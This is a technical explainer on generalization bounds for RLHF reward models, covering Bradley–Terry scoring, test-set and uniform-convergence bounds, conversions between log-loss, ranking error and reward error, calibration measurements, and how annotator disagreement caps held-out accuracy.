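# Generalization bounds for reward models and the held-out preference accuracy actually observed

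## Reward models, held-out accuracy and what a generalization bound promises

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to a prompt, giving higher scores to those that people are likely to prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons and then use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model's answers to earn higher scores. People can't rate every answer produced during RLHF, so the reward model has to work on responses that no annotator has seen. Developers check this by measuring held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons that the reward model ranks the same way the annotator did. Statistical learning theory provides generalization bounds, which are inequalities that limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. A bound can be mathematically correct and still be very far from the accuracy measured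 in experiments.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on n preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred response. The labels need not come from paid annotators. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses about 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and labels the answer with more net votes as preferred.

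The network usually begins as a language model pretrained to predict text. In the standard conversion, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers attach a small linear layer, called the scalar head, that maps the model's internal state at the end of the response to a single number. They run the network on each of the two responses, with the prompt in front, to get the rewards r₁ and r₂.

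The Bradley–Terry model turns these rewards into a probability. Write η for the preference probability, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response of the pair. The Bradley–Terry assumption is that

η = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model gives one answer a reward of 2.1 and another a reward of 1.0. The difference is 1.1 and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts a 75% chance that an annotator picks the first answer. Rewards of 102.1 and 101.0 would give the same 75%, because only the difference enters the formula.

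Training lowers the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the model gave the first answer a probability of 0.75, the log-loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29, when the annotator chose that answer and −ln 0.25, or 1.39, when the annotator chose the second. A model that gives every pair 50% has a log-loss of ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the label. According to Lambert, developers usually pass through the data only once because repeated passes lead to overfitting, in which the network memorizes the labels of particular pairs and loses the pattern behind them. Wang and colleagues also used a single pass, even with 15 million pairs.

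*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number per response captures them, that only the difference between rewards matters, and that pairs are independent, with no effects of the individual annotator. It acknowledges that these assumptions often fail in practice. Intransitive preferences limit what any reward model can express. Dependence between pairs undermines the generalization bounds, because nearly all of them treat the n pairs as independent draws from one source.

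### Four sources of error

Let L(f) be the expected loss of a reward model f, its average loss over all the pairs that the data source could produce, and let the training loss L̂(f) be its average loss over the n training pairs. The generalization gap is L(f) − L̂(f). Excess risk is L(f) − L*, where L* is the lowest expected loss that any predictor can reach. A reward model that assigns a 50% probability to each response in every pair has a generalization gap of zero and is useless, so a small gap is little evidence of a good model unless the training loss is also known.

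In the example above, suppose that annotators split 65 to 35 in favour of the first answer. A predictor that assigned that answer a probability of 65% would have an expected log-loss of 0.647. The reward model assigns it 75% and has an expected log-loss of 0.672, so its excess risk is 0.025. If the loss is the error rate instead, the excess risk on this pair is zero, because the model ranks the more popular answer first and no predictor can do better.

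The loss that a developer meets in use splits exactly into four parts. Call the trained model f̂ and the best model in its class f°, where the class is the set of all functions that the network could compute with some setting of its weights. Write L_new for expected loss on the data where the developer applies the model. Then

L_new(f̂) = L* + [L(f°) − L*] + [L(f̂) − L(f°)] + [L_new(f̂) − L(f̂)].

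L* is the label noise, the error that remains even for the best possible predictor. When annotators split 65 to 35 on a comparison, any prediction will disagree with at least 35% of individual labels, so annotator agreement limits held-out accuracy.

**Limits of the model class** account for the term L(f°) − L*. Suppose that, for three answers to one prompt, 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. A predictor that treats each pair separately can reach 70% accuracy. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it must go against the majority on at least one of the three pairs, which limits its accuracy to (70 + 70 + 30) / 3, or about 57%, however much data it is trained on.

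**Limited data** accounts for L(f̂) − L(f°), the extra expected loss from training on n pairs instead of an unlimited supply. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds this part together with the limits of the class. Its lemma caps the excess risk at the class's approximation error plus twice the largest gap, over all models in the class, between average loss on the sample and expected loss. The gap counts twice because the training loss of f° can exceed its expected loss by at most one gap, and the expected loss of the trained model f̂ can exceed its training loss by at most another. The training loss of f̂ is no higher than that of f°, because training picked the minimum. The argument therefore needs a network that minimizes training loss over the whole class, which a single pass of gradient steps may not produce. The theorem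 also assumes plain fully connected networks with no pretraining, so it describes an idealized reward model.

**Change of data source** is L_new(f̂) − L(f̂). Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested the resulting models on other data. The StackExchange version reached 84.4% on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and 62.8% on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two language models. The Arena votes probably also contain more label noise, so a poorer match with StackExchange doesn't explain the whole difference, and accuracy alone can't separate the two causes. RLHF also changes the data source, because the language model drifts towards responses unlike those in the training pairs, which can lead to overoptimization.

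### The bound from a test set

Under a standard generalization bound, the expected error is at most a quantity we can compute, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data. Here δ is the accepted risk of an unrepresentative draw, so at δ = 0.05 the bound holds with 95% confidence.

The simplest example needs only a test set of m fresh pairs that played no part in training. Score each pair 1 if the reward model orders it wrongly and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value, and Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, derives from it the bound

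expected error ≤ test error + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

At 95% confidence, ln(2/δ) is 3.69. For 10,000 pairs, dividing this by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The margin applies in both directions, so a reward model with 70% accuracy on the test pairs has, at that confidence, a true accuracy between 68.6% and 71.4%. With 1,000 pairs the margin is 4.3 points, and halving any margin takes four times as many pairs. The formula does not include the network's size, architecture or training. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) calls this the most common way of bounding a deep network's error and describes a sharper version that uses the binomial distribution of the number of mistakes directly. At 70% accuracy and 10,000 pairs, that version reduces the margin to about 0.9 points.

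The inequality requires test pairs that are drawn independently from the distribution of interest and were not already used to train or choose the model. Pairs that share a prompt are not fully independent, so 10,000 pairs built from 500 prompts carry less information than the formula assumes. If a team trains 20 reward models and reports the one with the highest test accuracy, that model's lead may be partly luck. The team can correct for this by requiring the inequality to hold for all 20 models at once, with a failure probability of δ/20 for each. The margin then becomes √( ln(40/δ) / (2m) ), which is 1.8 points for the same 10,000 pairs.

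### Every model in the class

Training also selects one network from an enormous set of candidates, using the training pairs as the test. A network that has memorized its n labels has zero training error, and a careless use of Hoeffding's inequality would then imply near-perfect accuracy on new pairs. Nagarajan explains in detail why this fails. The inequality applies to a model fixed before the data are drawn. For any such model, datasets that give a misleading estimate of its accuracy are rare, but they differ from model to model, and the training set may be misleading for the very network trained on it.

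Uniform convergence repairs the argument in the way that the team with 20 models did. It puts the words "for every model" inside the probability:

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in the class, L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ ε(n, δ).

Since the inequality covers every model in the class simultaneously, it covers whichever one training selects, but ε grows with the richness of the class. In the textbook version, where the number of parameters p measures richness, ε is of the order of √(p/n). For a network of 7 billion parameters and 800,000 pairs, the size that Wang and colleagues used, that comes to about 94, or 9,400%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound doesn't constrain the reward model's error rate.

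A generalization bound is vacuous if it adds nothing to what one knows without data. A bound on the error rate is always vacuous at 100% or above, and for preference pairs the threshold drops to 50%, the error from tossing a coin. This leaves theorists much less room than they have with easy image datasets. A reward model with 63% accuracy has an error of 37%, so a bound more than 13 points above that is worse than the coin. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a uniform convergence bound may be valid and yet numerically loose for networks that fit their training data completely.

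The test-set bound is hard to beat on precision, but it doesn't explain why the model generalizes. As Nagarajan puts it, the bound amounts to saying that the learner does well on unseen data because it did well on held-out data. It doesn't show why a network with far more parameters than training pairs avoids memorizing them, or predict how much another 100,000 pairs would help. It also uses up labels. A test set of 10,000 comparisons is small beside a training set of 800,000, but it is larger than some human preference datasets, which have only about 7,000 pairs. A bound computed from training data is worth having if it saves those labels, explains the result, or helps a developer decide what to collect and train next.

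### Level, trend and ordering

A bound can predict the observations in several senses. Nagarajan distinguishes bounds that are numerically tight, bounds that move in parallel with the true gap, and bounds that only rank models correctly. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven requirements for a predictive theory, including closeness to the true error, the right response to more data and to harder data, and sensitivity to differences between architectures. For reward models, it is useful to distinguish three tests.

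**Level** is the simplest of them. If held-out error is 30%, a bound of 33% is close enough to pass, but a bound of 49% is too loose to count for much, although both are non-vacuous.

A bound has the right **trend** if it falls as n grows, at about the same pace as measured error, and responds to model size and label noise as measured error does. A bound can be ten times too large at every point and still have the right trend. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite bounds with the wrong trend, built on the spectral norms of the weight matrices (a measure of how much each layer can stretch its input). These bounds increase with the size of the training set while the measured error decreases.

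**Ordering** requires only that, among several models, the one with the lower bound has the lower error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared about 40 complexity measures with the observed generalization gaps. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which scores each pair of models +1 if the measure and the gap agree on their order and −1 if they disagree, then averages the scores. The bound based on the product of spectral norms had a strongly negative correlation, meaning it tended to be higher for models with smaller gaps. Measures of how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights did best. Even a measure that reflected only network depth would score 0.36, so they added a stricter version of the test that varies one training setting at a time, on which the same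 measure scored 0.11.

Training error alone can rank models quite well, and a bound should improve on it. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, the bound computed from training data alone had a correlation of 0.79 with test error. Plain training error had the same correlation to four decimal places, as one would expect if the bound adds an equal margin to every model. A companion term reached 0.99 when its calculation used validation images, but the bound then relies partly on held-out data.

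In practice, a measure can pass one of the three tests and fail another. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, held data and architecture fixed and changed one training setting at a time. A tenfold change in the learning rate barely affected the test error of an image classifier, but it reversed the direction in which one popular norm-based measure responded to corrupted labels. A well-regarded measure from the PAC-Bayes family, which compares the trained weights with a reference distribution chosen in advance, was more stable under such changes. But it gave almost identical values for three image datasets of very different difficulty, so it captured neither their order nor the different slopes of their learning curves. A third bound, which depends on how likely random weights are to fit the training data, came close to the measured error and followed the changes in difficulty. By construction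 it does not depend on the choice of optimizer, so it cannot rank two networks that differ only in training method.

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, where the correct label is seldom in dispute. Preference data makes the ordering test harder, because the ranking of two reward models can change with the evaluation set. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the reward model trained on Quora pairs beat the one trained on Reddit pairs on the Chatbot Arena votes, 60.2% to 55.1%, but lost to it on RewardBench, 69.0% to 77.0%. A bound computed from the training pairs gives each model only one number, so it cannot reproduce both rankings.

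## Log-loss, ranking error and reward error are three different quantities

Theorems about reward models differ in the loss they bound. Some bound excess log-loss, because training minimizes log-loss. Others bound excess ranking error, which is the accuracy of the best possible predictor minus the accuracy of the reward model. Still others bound reward error, the distance between the learned rewards and the true rewards that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, generate the annotators' choices. Experiments mostly report accuracy, so comparing them with a theorem about log-loss or reward error requires converting its bound into one on accuracy. Some of these conversions loosen the bound only a little, but one makes it almost uninformative.

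### From log-loss to ranking error

Take one pair with preference probability η, and let p = σ(r₁ − r₂) be the probability that the reward model gives to the first response. Averaged over annotators, the model's log-loss on this pair is −η ln p − (1 − η) ln(1 − p). This expression is smallest at p = η, and subtracting its smallest value leaves

KL(η‖p) = η ln(η/p) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probability lies from the true one. It is zero only when the two are equal. A model's excess log-loss is the average of KL(η‖p) over all the pairs the source could produce. On the 65–35 pair from the previous section, the divergence equals the excess risk of 0.025 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

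Ranking error depends only on whether p is above or below one half. If p and η are on the same side, the model ranks the more popular response first and loses no accuracy. If they are on opposite sides, it loses |2η − 1|, which is 20 percentage points on a 60–40 split.

In that losing case the distance between p and η is at least |η − ½|, so the loss is at most 2|p − η|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives 2(p − η)² ≤ KL(η‖p), so the loss on the pair is at most √(2 KL(η‖p)). An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, and for the whole model this yields

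excess ranking error ≤ √(2 × excess log-loss).

An excess log-loss of 0.02 nats can therefore reduce accuracy by up to √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. This worst case can occur if annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair and the model always gives the more popular response a probability just under 50%. The model's excess log-loss is then about 0.02 nats, and its accuracy is 40%, compared with a best possible 60%.

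Other models with the same excess log-loss lose much less accuracy. The model that predicted 75% on the 65–35 pair has a slightly larger excess and ranks the pair correctly. If the 0.02 nats come entirely from one tenth of the pairs, at 0.2 nats each, the accuracy loss is at most 0.1 × √0.4, or 6.3 points. Because the bound scales with the square root of the excess log-loss, lowering it from 20 points to 2 requires an excess a hundred times smaller.

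### Why accuracy does not control log-loss

The converse fails, because multiplying every reward by the same positive constant changes no ordering but can make the log-loss arbitrarily large. In the 65–35 example the rewards differed by 1.1. Multiplied by 10, they differ by 11, and the model gives the first answer a probability of 99.998%. For labels from the 35% of annotators who prefer the second answer, the log-loss is now 11, so the expected log-loss rises from 0.67 to about 3.85 while accuracy stays the same. A model that always predicts 50% has a log-loss of 0.69.

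If the network inflates its rewards during training, held-out log-loss can therefore get worse while held-out accuracy stays level or improves. Developers can undo a uniform inflation after training by dividing all rewards by one constant chosen on held-out pairs.

Log-loss is also harder to bound than accuracy because it has no upper limit, and Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded quantity. If a developer caps reward differences at 5 in either direction, log-loss varies over a range of 5 nats, and the test-set margin for 10,000 pairs grows from 0.0136 to 0.068 nats, more than three times the 0.02 in the example above. This is a worst-case margin, and a margin based on the actual spread of the losses would usually be much narrower. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, handle the same difficulty by capping the logarithm inside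 the KL divergence at a constant B. Their theorem bounds the capped excess log-loss of a neural network that maps a fixed numerical representation of prompt and response to a reward. It holds for sufficiently large n and leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives a rate of improvement but no figure for a particular dataset.

### From log-loss to reward error

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward difference of a pair is Δ = ln(η/(1 − η)). Write Δ̂ for the learned difference r₁ − r₂. By the mean value theorem,

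p − η = σ′(z) (Δ̂ − Δ) for some z between Δ and Δ̂,

where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 at zero and decays towards zero on both sides. If no true or learned difference exceeds R in size, the slope is at least σ′(R), and so

|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ |p − η| / σ′(R), with 1/σ′(R) = e^R + 2 + e^(−R).

The constant that converts a bound on |p − η| into a bound on reward error grows exponentially with the reward range R. When the excess log-loss is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the average of |p − η| to √(0.02/2) = 0.1. For R = 5 the constant is about 150, so the average reward error is at most 150 × 0.1 = 15. This bound is vacuous because two numbers between −5 and 5 can't be more than 10 apart.

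Part of that looseness comes from Pinsker's inequality. The KL divergence equals ½σ′(z)(Δ̂ − Δ)² for some z between the two differences, and using this directly limits the root-mean-square reward error to √(2 × 0.02 / σ′(R)), or about 2.5 for R = 5. This bound still grows exponentially in R, but with half the exponent. The table gives both bounds for an excess log-loss of 0.02 nats.

| Largest reward difference R | Annotator split at R | 1/σ′(R) | Reward error allowed, via Pinsker | Reward error allowed, directly | Largest possible error |
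|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73–27 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 2 | 88–12 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 99.3–0.7 | 150 | 15 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 99.995–0.005 | 22,000 | 2,200 | 30 | 20 |

Lopsided comparisons carry little information about the size of a reward difference. If the true difference is 5 and the model estimates 3.25, it predicts a preference probability of 96.3% instead of 99.3%, which adds about 0.02 nats to the expected log-loss. If the true difference is 0.875 and the model estimates −0.875, the reward error is also 1.75, but it adds 0.36 nats, about 18 times as much.

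In the other direction, a bound on reward error converts easily into one on log-loss, which in turn implies one on accuracy. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so the excess log-loss is at most one eighth of the mean squared reward error, and a root-mean-square error of 0.4 guarantees an excess of at most 0.02 nats.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential constant in the theory of online RLHF, where annotators label new responses while the policy is still training, to this division by the slope. The paper points out that large reward ranges are common in practice, since a question with a unique correct answer has responses that nearly everyone prefers to others. It avoids the exponential constant by choosing the comparisons differently. Let R_max be the largest true reward difference, and compare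 a candidate response with an opponent whose true reward is at most 1 lower. The candidate's true reward then falls short of the best response's by at most 20 R_max times the difference between their chances of beating that opponent. This factor is 100 at R_max = 5 and 200 at R_max = 10, while dividing by the slope gives about 150 and 22,000. The algorithm keeps opponents strong enough by periodically replacing the policy that generates them with the latest trained one. This method does not help a developer whose preference pairs already exist.

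Sun and colleagues similarly recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, based on their own conversion, which contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)). But they also note that annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, which favors comparing responses further apart. In their worked case, where rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, 67.5% of labels match the true order at one spread of rewards and 84.3% when the variance is ten times as large. In a dataset of near-ties, each correct label would help estimate reward sizes precisely, but many labels would be wrong.

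Absolute ratings avoid the conversion from log-loss to reward error. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one output of a network on preference pairs and others, with squared error, on numerical scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The training loss for the attribute outputs is itself a reward error, with no logistic function in between. However, good human ratings are hard to collect at scale, and Zhang and colleagues consider ratings from language models to be of low quality.

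### Shifts, cycles and the choice of noise

Even knowing η exactly for every pair would determine the rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt. A theorem about reward error can therefore cover only reward differences within a prompt, unless annotators also compare responses to different prompts. In that case, a single overall constant remains unknown.

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change its predicted preferences, but it can make disagreement between several models a misleading measure of uncertainty. If one model gives two answers 2.1 and 1.0 and another gives them 12.1 and 11.0, both predict a 75% chance that the first answer is preferred, yet the standard deviation of the first answer's reward is about 7. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, addresses this with a training penalty that pulls rewards towards zero.

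If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, reward error is undefined because no true rewards exist. Log-loss and ranking error remain well defined, but the model with the lowest log-loss may not have the lowest ranking error. In the three-answer cycle from the previous section, log-loss is minimized by giving all three answers equal scores. These scores predict 50% on every pair, with an excess log-loss of 0.082 and an accuracy of 50%, whereas any strict ordering is 57% accurate. More data would bring the trained scores closer to equal, so it would not close this 7-point gap in accuracy.

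Preferences can also be transitive and still break the assumption. Sun and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry requires each response to have a fixed true reward, each annotator to add a personal bias, and the difference between the biases for two responses to follow a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives the Thurstone model. The two models imply similar reward differences for pairs near an even split but different ones for lopsided pairs. If their scales are matched at a 60–40 split, a 99.3% preference corresponds to a difference of 5 under Bradley–Terry and about 4 under Thurstone, although both models rank every pair the same way.

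### The argument that only order matters

Sun and colleagues go further and argue from that agreement on order that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it puts any two responses in the same order as the true rewards do. Developers use a reward model to pick out good responses, and any increasing transformation of the true reward picks out the same ones. Minimizing log-loss also requires accurate probabilities, which is a harder task. Sun and colleagues therefore propose an alternative, which is to train an ordinary classifier to label each response separately as chosen or rejected and use its output as the reward.

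The true order of two responses cannot be observed, so they relate agreement with it to agreement with noisy labels. They assume that annotators pick the truly better response with a probability that starts at one half for equal rewards and rises with the reward difference. They prove that if a model agrees with the labels on a share 1 − δε of pairs, with ε below 0.15, it agrees with the true order on at least 1 − 4ε − δ − κ, where κ is the share of pairs on which annotators fall short of a required reliability. This guarantee is better than chance only if agreement with the labels exceeds 98.4%, and at that threshold annotators must be right about 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. For a reward model with 70% accuracy, the bound is vacuous.

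A simpler calculation supports their claim better. If annotators pick the truly better response 70% of the time on every pair, a model that orders a share w of the pairs wrongly has an expected accuracy of 0.7 − 0.4w. A model with 66% expected accuracy therefore orders 90% of pairs correctly, and higher expected accuracy always means more pairs ordered correctly. If reliability varies between pairs, wrongly ordering a near-tie barely lowers accuracy, so accuracy no longer determines the exact share of pairs ordered correctly.

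The claim also depends on how developers use the rewards. Best-of-N sampling draws several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, so only the order matters. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting policy. Chen and colleagues give the known solution, in which the trained policy's probability for a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 2.1 and 1.0, then with β = 1 the trained policy chooses the first over the second 75% of the time. If both rewards are multiplied by 10, that rises to 99.998%. Raising β tenfold undoes a constant factor, but no choice of β undoes a transformation that stretches high rewards more than low ones. Order consistency is therefore too weak a target for this kind of training, and even rewards that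 are accurate on average need not produce a good policy.

### How well calibrated reward models are

Researchers seldom report excess log-loss because it requires knowing η, but several groups have measured calibration. If a reward model is calibrated, the responses it favours with 75% probability win 75% of the time. The usual statistic is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between mean predicted probability and observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size.

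Applying Pinsker's inequality to each bin shows that excess log-loss is at least 2 × ECE², so an ECE of 0.1 implies at least 0.02 nats. A low ECE does not guarantee a low excess log-loss. For example, if the evaluation counts every pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero.

*RewardUQ* trained reward models built on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on about 62,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. All of its methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, and their more confident predictions were slightly overconfident. These results may make reward models in general look better calibrated than they are, since the experimenters chose training settings partly by requiring an ECE under 0.05 on validation data.

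*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports larger calibration errors for three 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench, using ten bins, and the more accurate models were better calibrated. The baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, had 69.6% accuracy and an ECE of 26.7%. The paper's own reward model, which predicts ordered ratings, reached 81.0% and 10.6%, and a further fine-tuned version reached 90.9% and 5.2%. The ECE here covers three quality tiers (bad, normal and good), so the floor for pairs does not apply.

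Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They evaluated the models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, that were trained with Bradley–Terry. They used five categories of prompt, and each prompt had four responses, one of them correct. They turned the four rewards into probabilities of being the best response with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. They then pooled these probabilities over all prompts and positions and computed the ECE with ten equal-width bins.

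Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too. Calibration correlated most strongly, though imperfectly, with the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction-following. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two a small slip makes an answer wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less well. The formula in their appendix divides each raw reward by the sum of the four, but Bradley–Terry rewards must be exponentiated first. It is unclear whether the code did this, and the results depend on it.

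Both RewardBench versions test a model's confidence against a fixed correct answer, not against η. If 70% of annotators prefer the better response in each pair (η = 0.7) and a model predicts exactly 70%, its excess log-loss on the annotators' labels is zero. On a benchmark that always counts the better response as correct, the same model has an ECE of 0.3. Testing calibration against η would take several independent labels per pair.

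The table sets the quantity that each kind of theorem controls beside the nearest thing that experiments report.

| Kind of theorem | Quantity it controls | Consequence for held-out accuracy | What experiments report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate bounds, such as the test-set bound | Ranking error on annotators' labels | Direct | Held-out accuracy |
| Log-loss bounds, as in Sun and colleagues | Expected KL divergence between η and p | Within √(2 × excess log-loss) of the best possible | Held-out log-loss, which includes label noise; sometimes ECE |
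| Reward-recovery bounds, as in Sun and colleagues | Error in reward differences, if Bradley–Terry holds | Correct order wherever the error is smaller than the true difference | Nothing with human labels; measurable when a known gold reward generates the labels |
| Order-consistency bounds, as in Sun and colleagues | Agreement with the true order | None, since accuracy is the starting point | Held-out accuracy as a stand-in |
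| Online RLHF bounds, as in Chen and colleagues | True reward lost by the trained policy | None | Gold reward or benchmark scores of the policy |

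## How annotator disagreement limits held-out accuracy

A bound on excess ranking error predicts actual accuracy only if the best possible accuracy, called Bayes accuracy, is known. Bayes accuracy depends on how much annotators disagree. Researchers usually report annotator agreement next to held-out accuracy, but a reward model whose accuracy matches the agreement rate may still have room to improve. Agreement and Bayes accuracy are different functions of the same preference probabilities, and Bayes accuracy can be more than ten points higher.

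### Agreement and Bayes accuracy

On a pair with preference probability η, two independent annotators both choose the first response with probability η² and both choose the second with probability (1 − η)². Writing E for the average over all pairs,

annotator agreement a = E[η² + (1 − η)²].

The best predictor always picks the more popular response, so

Bayes accuracy = E[max(η, 1 − η)].

When 65% of annotators prefer one response in a pair, two annotators agree 54.5% of the time, while the best predictor, which always picks the more popular response, matches an annotator's label 65% of the time. Annotators predict each other less accurately because they pick the less popular response 35% of the time. A reward model can therefore predict labels better than a typical annotator by picking the more popular response more consistently.

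Let d = |η − ½| be a pair's distance from an even split. The two formulas then become

a = ½ + 2E[d²] and Bayes accuracy = ½ + E[d].

Since d never exceeds ½, d² is at most d/2, and so E[d] is at least 2E[d²], which is a − ½. In the other direction, the average of d is at most the square root of the average of d², which is √((a − ½)/2). Together these give

a ≤ Bayes accuracy ≤ ½ + √((a − ½)/2).

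For an agreement rate of 73%, the square root is √0.115, or 0.339, so the ceiling on held-out accuracy may lie between 73% and about 84%. The interval is widest at 62.5% agreement, where it runs from 62.5% to 75%. It has zero width only when annotators agree on every comparison or split evenly on every comparison.

### Two populations with 73% agreement

A dataset could fall at either end of the interval. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, two annotators agree 73% of the time and the best predictor reaches 84% accuracy. If annotators are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, two annotators still agree 73% of the time, because they agree on all the unanimous pairs and half of the rest. The best predictor then reaches only 73% accuracy, because it can do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs.

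A reward model that levels off at 73% is in a very different position in these two cases. In the dataset of unanimous pairs and coin flips, it has ordered every unanimous pair correctly and no further training will help. In the dataset of 84–16 pairs, it orders about 16% of pairs wrongly, because 0.84 − 0.68 × 0.16 is 0.73, and a better model could gain 11 points. A plateau at the agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that the model has reached the ceiling. (Theorists describe the difference between such datasets with margin conditions, which limit the share of pairs near an even split.)

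Real datasets fall somewhere in between. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from summary comparisons that OpenAI published, each with 22 votes. One pair split 11 to 11, and the other 22 to 0, which puts its η above 0.87 with 95% confidence. If η were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across pairs, agreement would be 67% and Bayes accuracy 75%.

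### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that every label is an independent draw from one population of annotators and that each test label comes from a single annotator.

Annotators' labels are not independent if the annotators discuss them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), the source of the OpenAI summary comparisons, reports that its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. An agreement rate measured after discussion would greatly overstate the accuracy ceiling for labels that people give separately.

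Disagreement can also come from stable differences in taste. Suppose that 70% of annotators always prefer the shorter answer and 30% always prefer the longer one. Then η is 0.7 on every pair, agreement is 58%, and a predictor with no information about the annotator can reach at most 70% accuracy. A predictor given each annotator's taste could reach 100%, and annotators relabelling the same pair would always repeat their earlier choice. The ceiling therefore depends on the information available to the model. On sites where users write their own prompts, the wording may hint at the user's taste, so a reward model could exceed a ceiling computed from other people's labels on the same pairs.

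Taste seems to explain much of the disagreement in recent data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several labels per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside those with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand and found that more than 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, format or an ambiguous request. Outright errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. These categories overlap, and the three researchers who sorted the examples agreed only moderately.

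Majority-vote test labels raise the ceiling on held-out accuracy. If 65% of annotators prefer one response in a pair, a three-person majority vote picks that response 72% of the time, and a five-person vote picks it 76% of the time. An evenly split pair stays at 50% however many people vote. For a dataset with 73% agreement, the ceiling on accuracy against three-person majority labels lies between 73% and 93%. A reward model that scores 80% against majority labels may still be far from the best possible accuracy.

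Wrong training labels and wrong test labels have different effects. If annotators split 65–35 on a pair of responses, flipping a random 30% of training labels changes the split to 56–44. The more popular response stays the same, so with unlimited data a reward model could still learn the correct order. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this label flipping on four preference datasets with models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Flipping 30% of the test labels would instead cut a 70% model's measured accuracy to 58% without changing the model.

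### Agreement rates beside reward-model accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data, so the ceiling on held-out accuracy lies between 72% and 83%. The largest reward model they fully tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labelers nearly as often as another labeler would, but an ensemble of labelers did better. The ensemble could do better only if the ceiling is above the agreement rate.

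They then tested the same reward model on summaries of news articles, which it had not seen in training. It matched the labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, while a 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 62.4%. Labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The larger model may still be below the accuracy ceiling, because 66.9% agreement is consistent with a ceiling as high as 79%. If η were the same for every pair, the model would be more than 8 points short.

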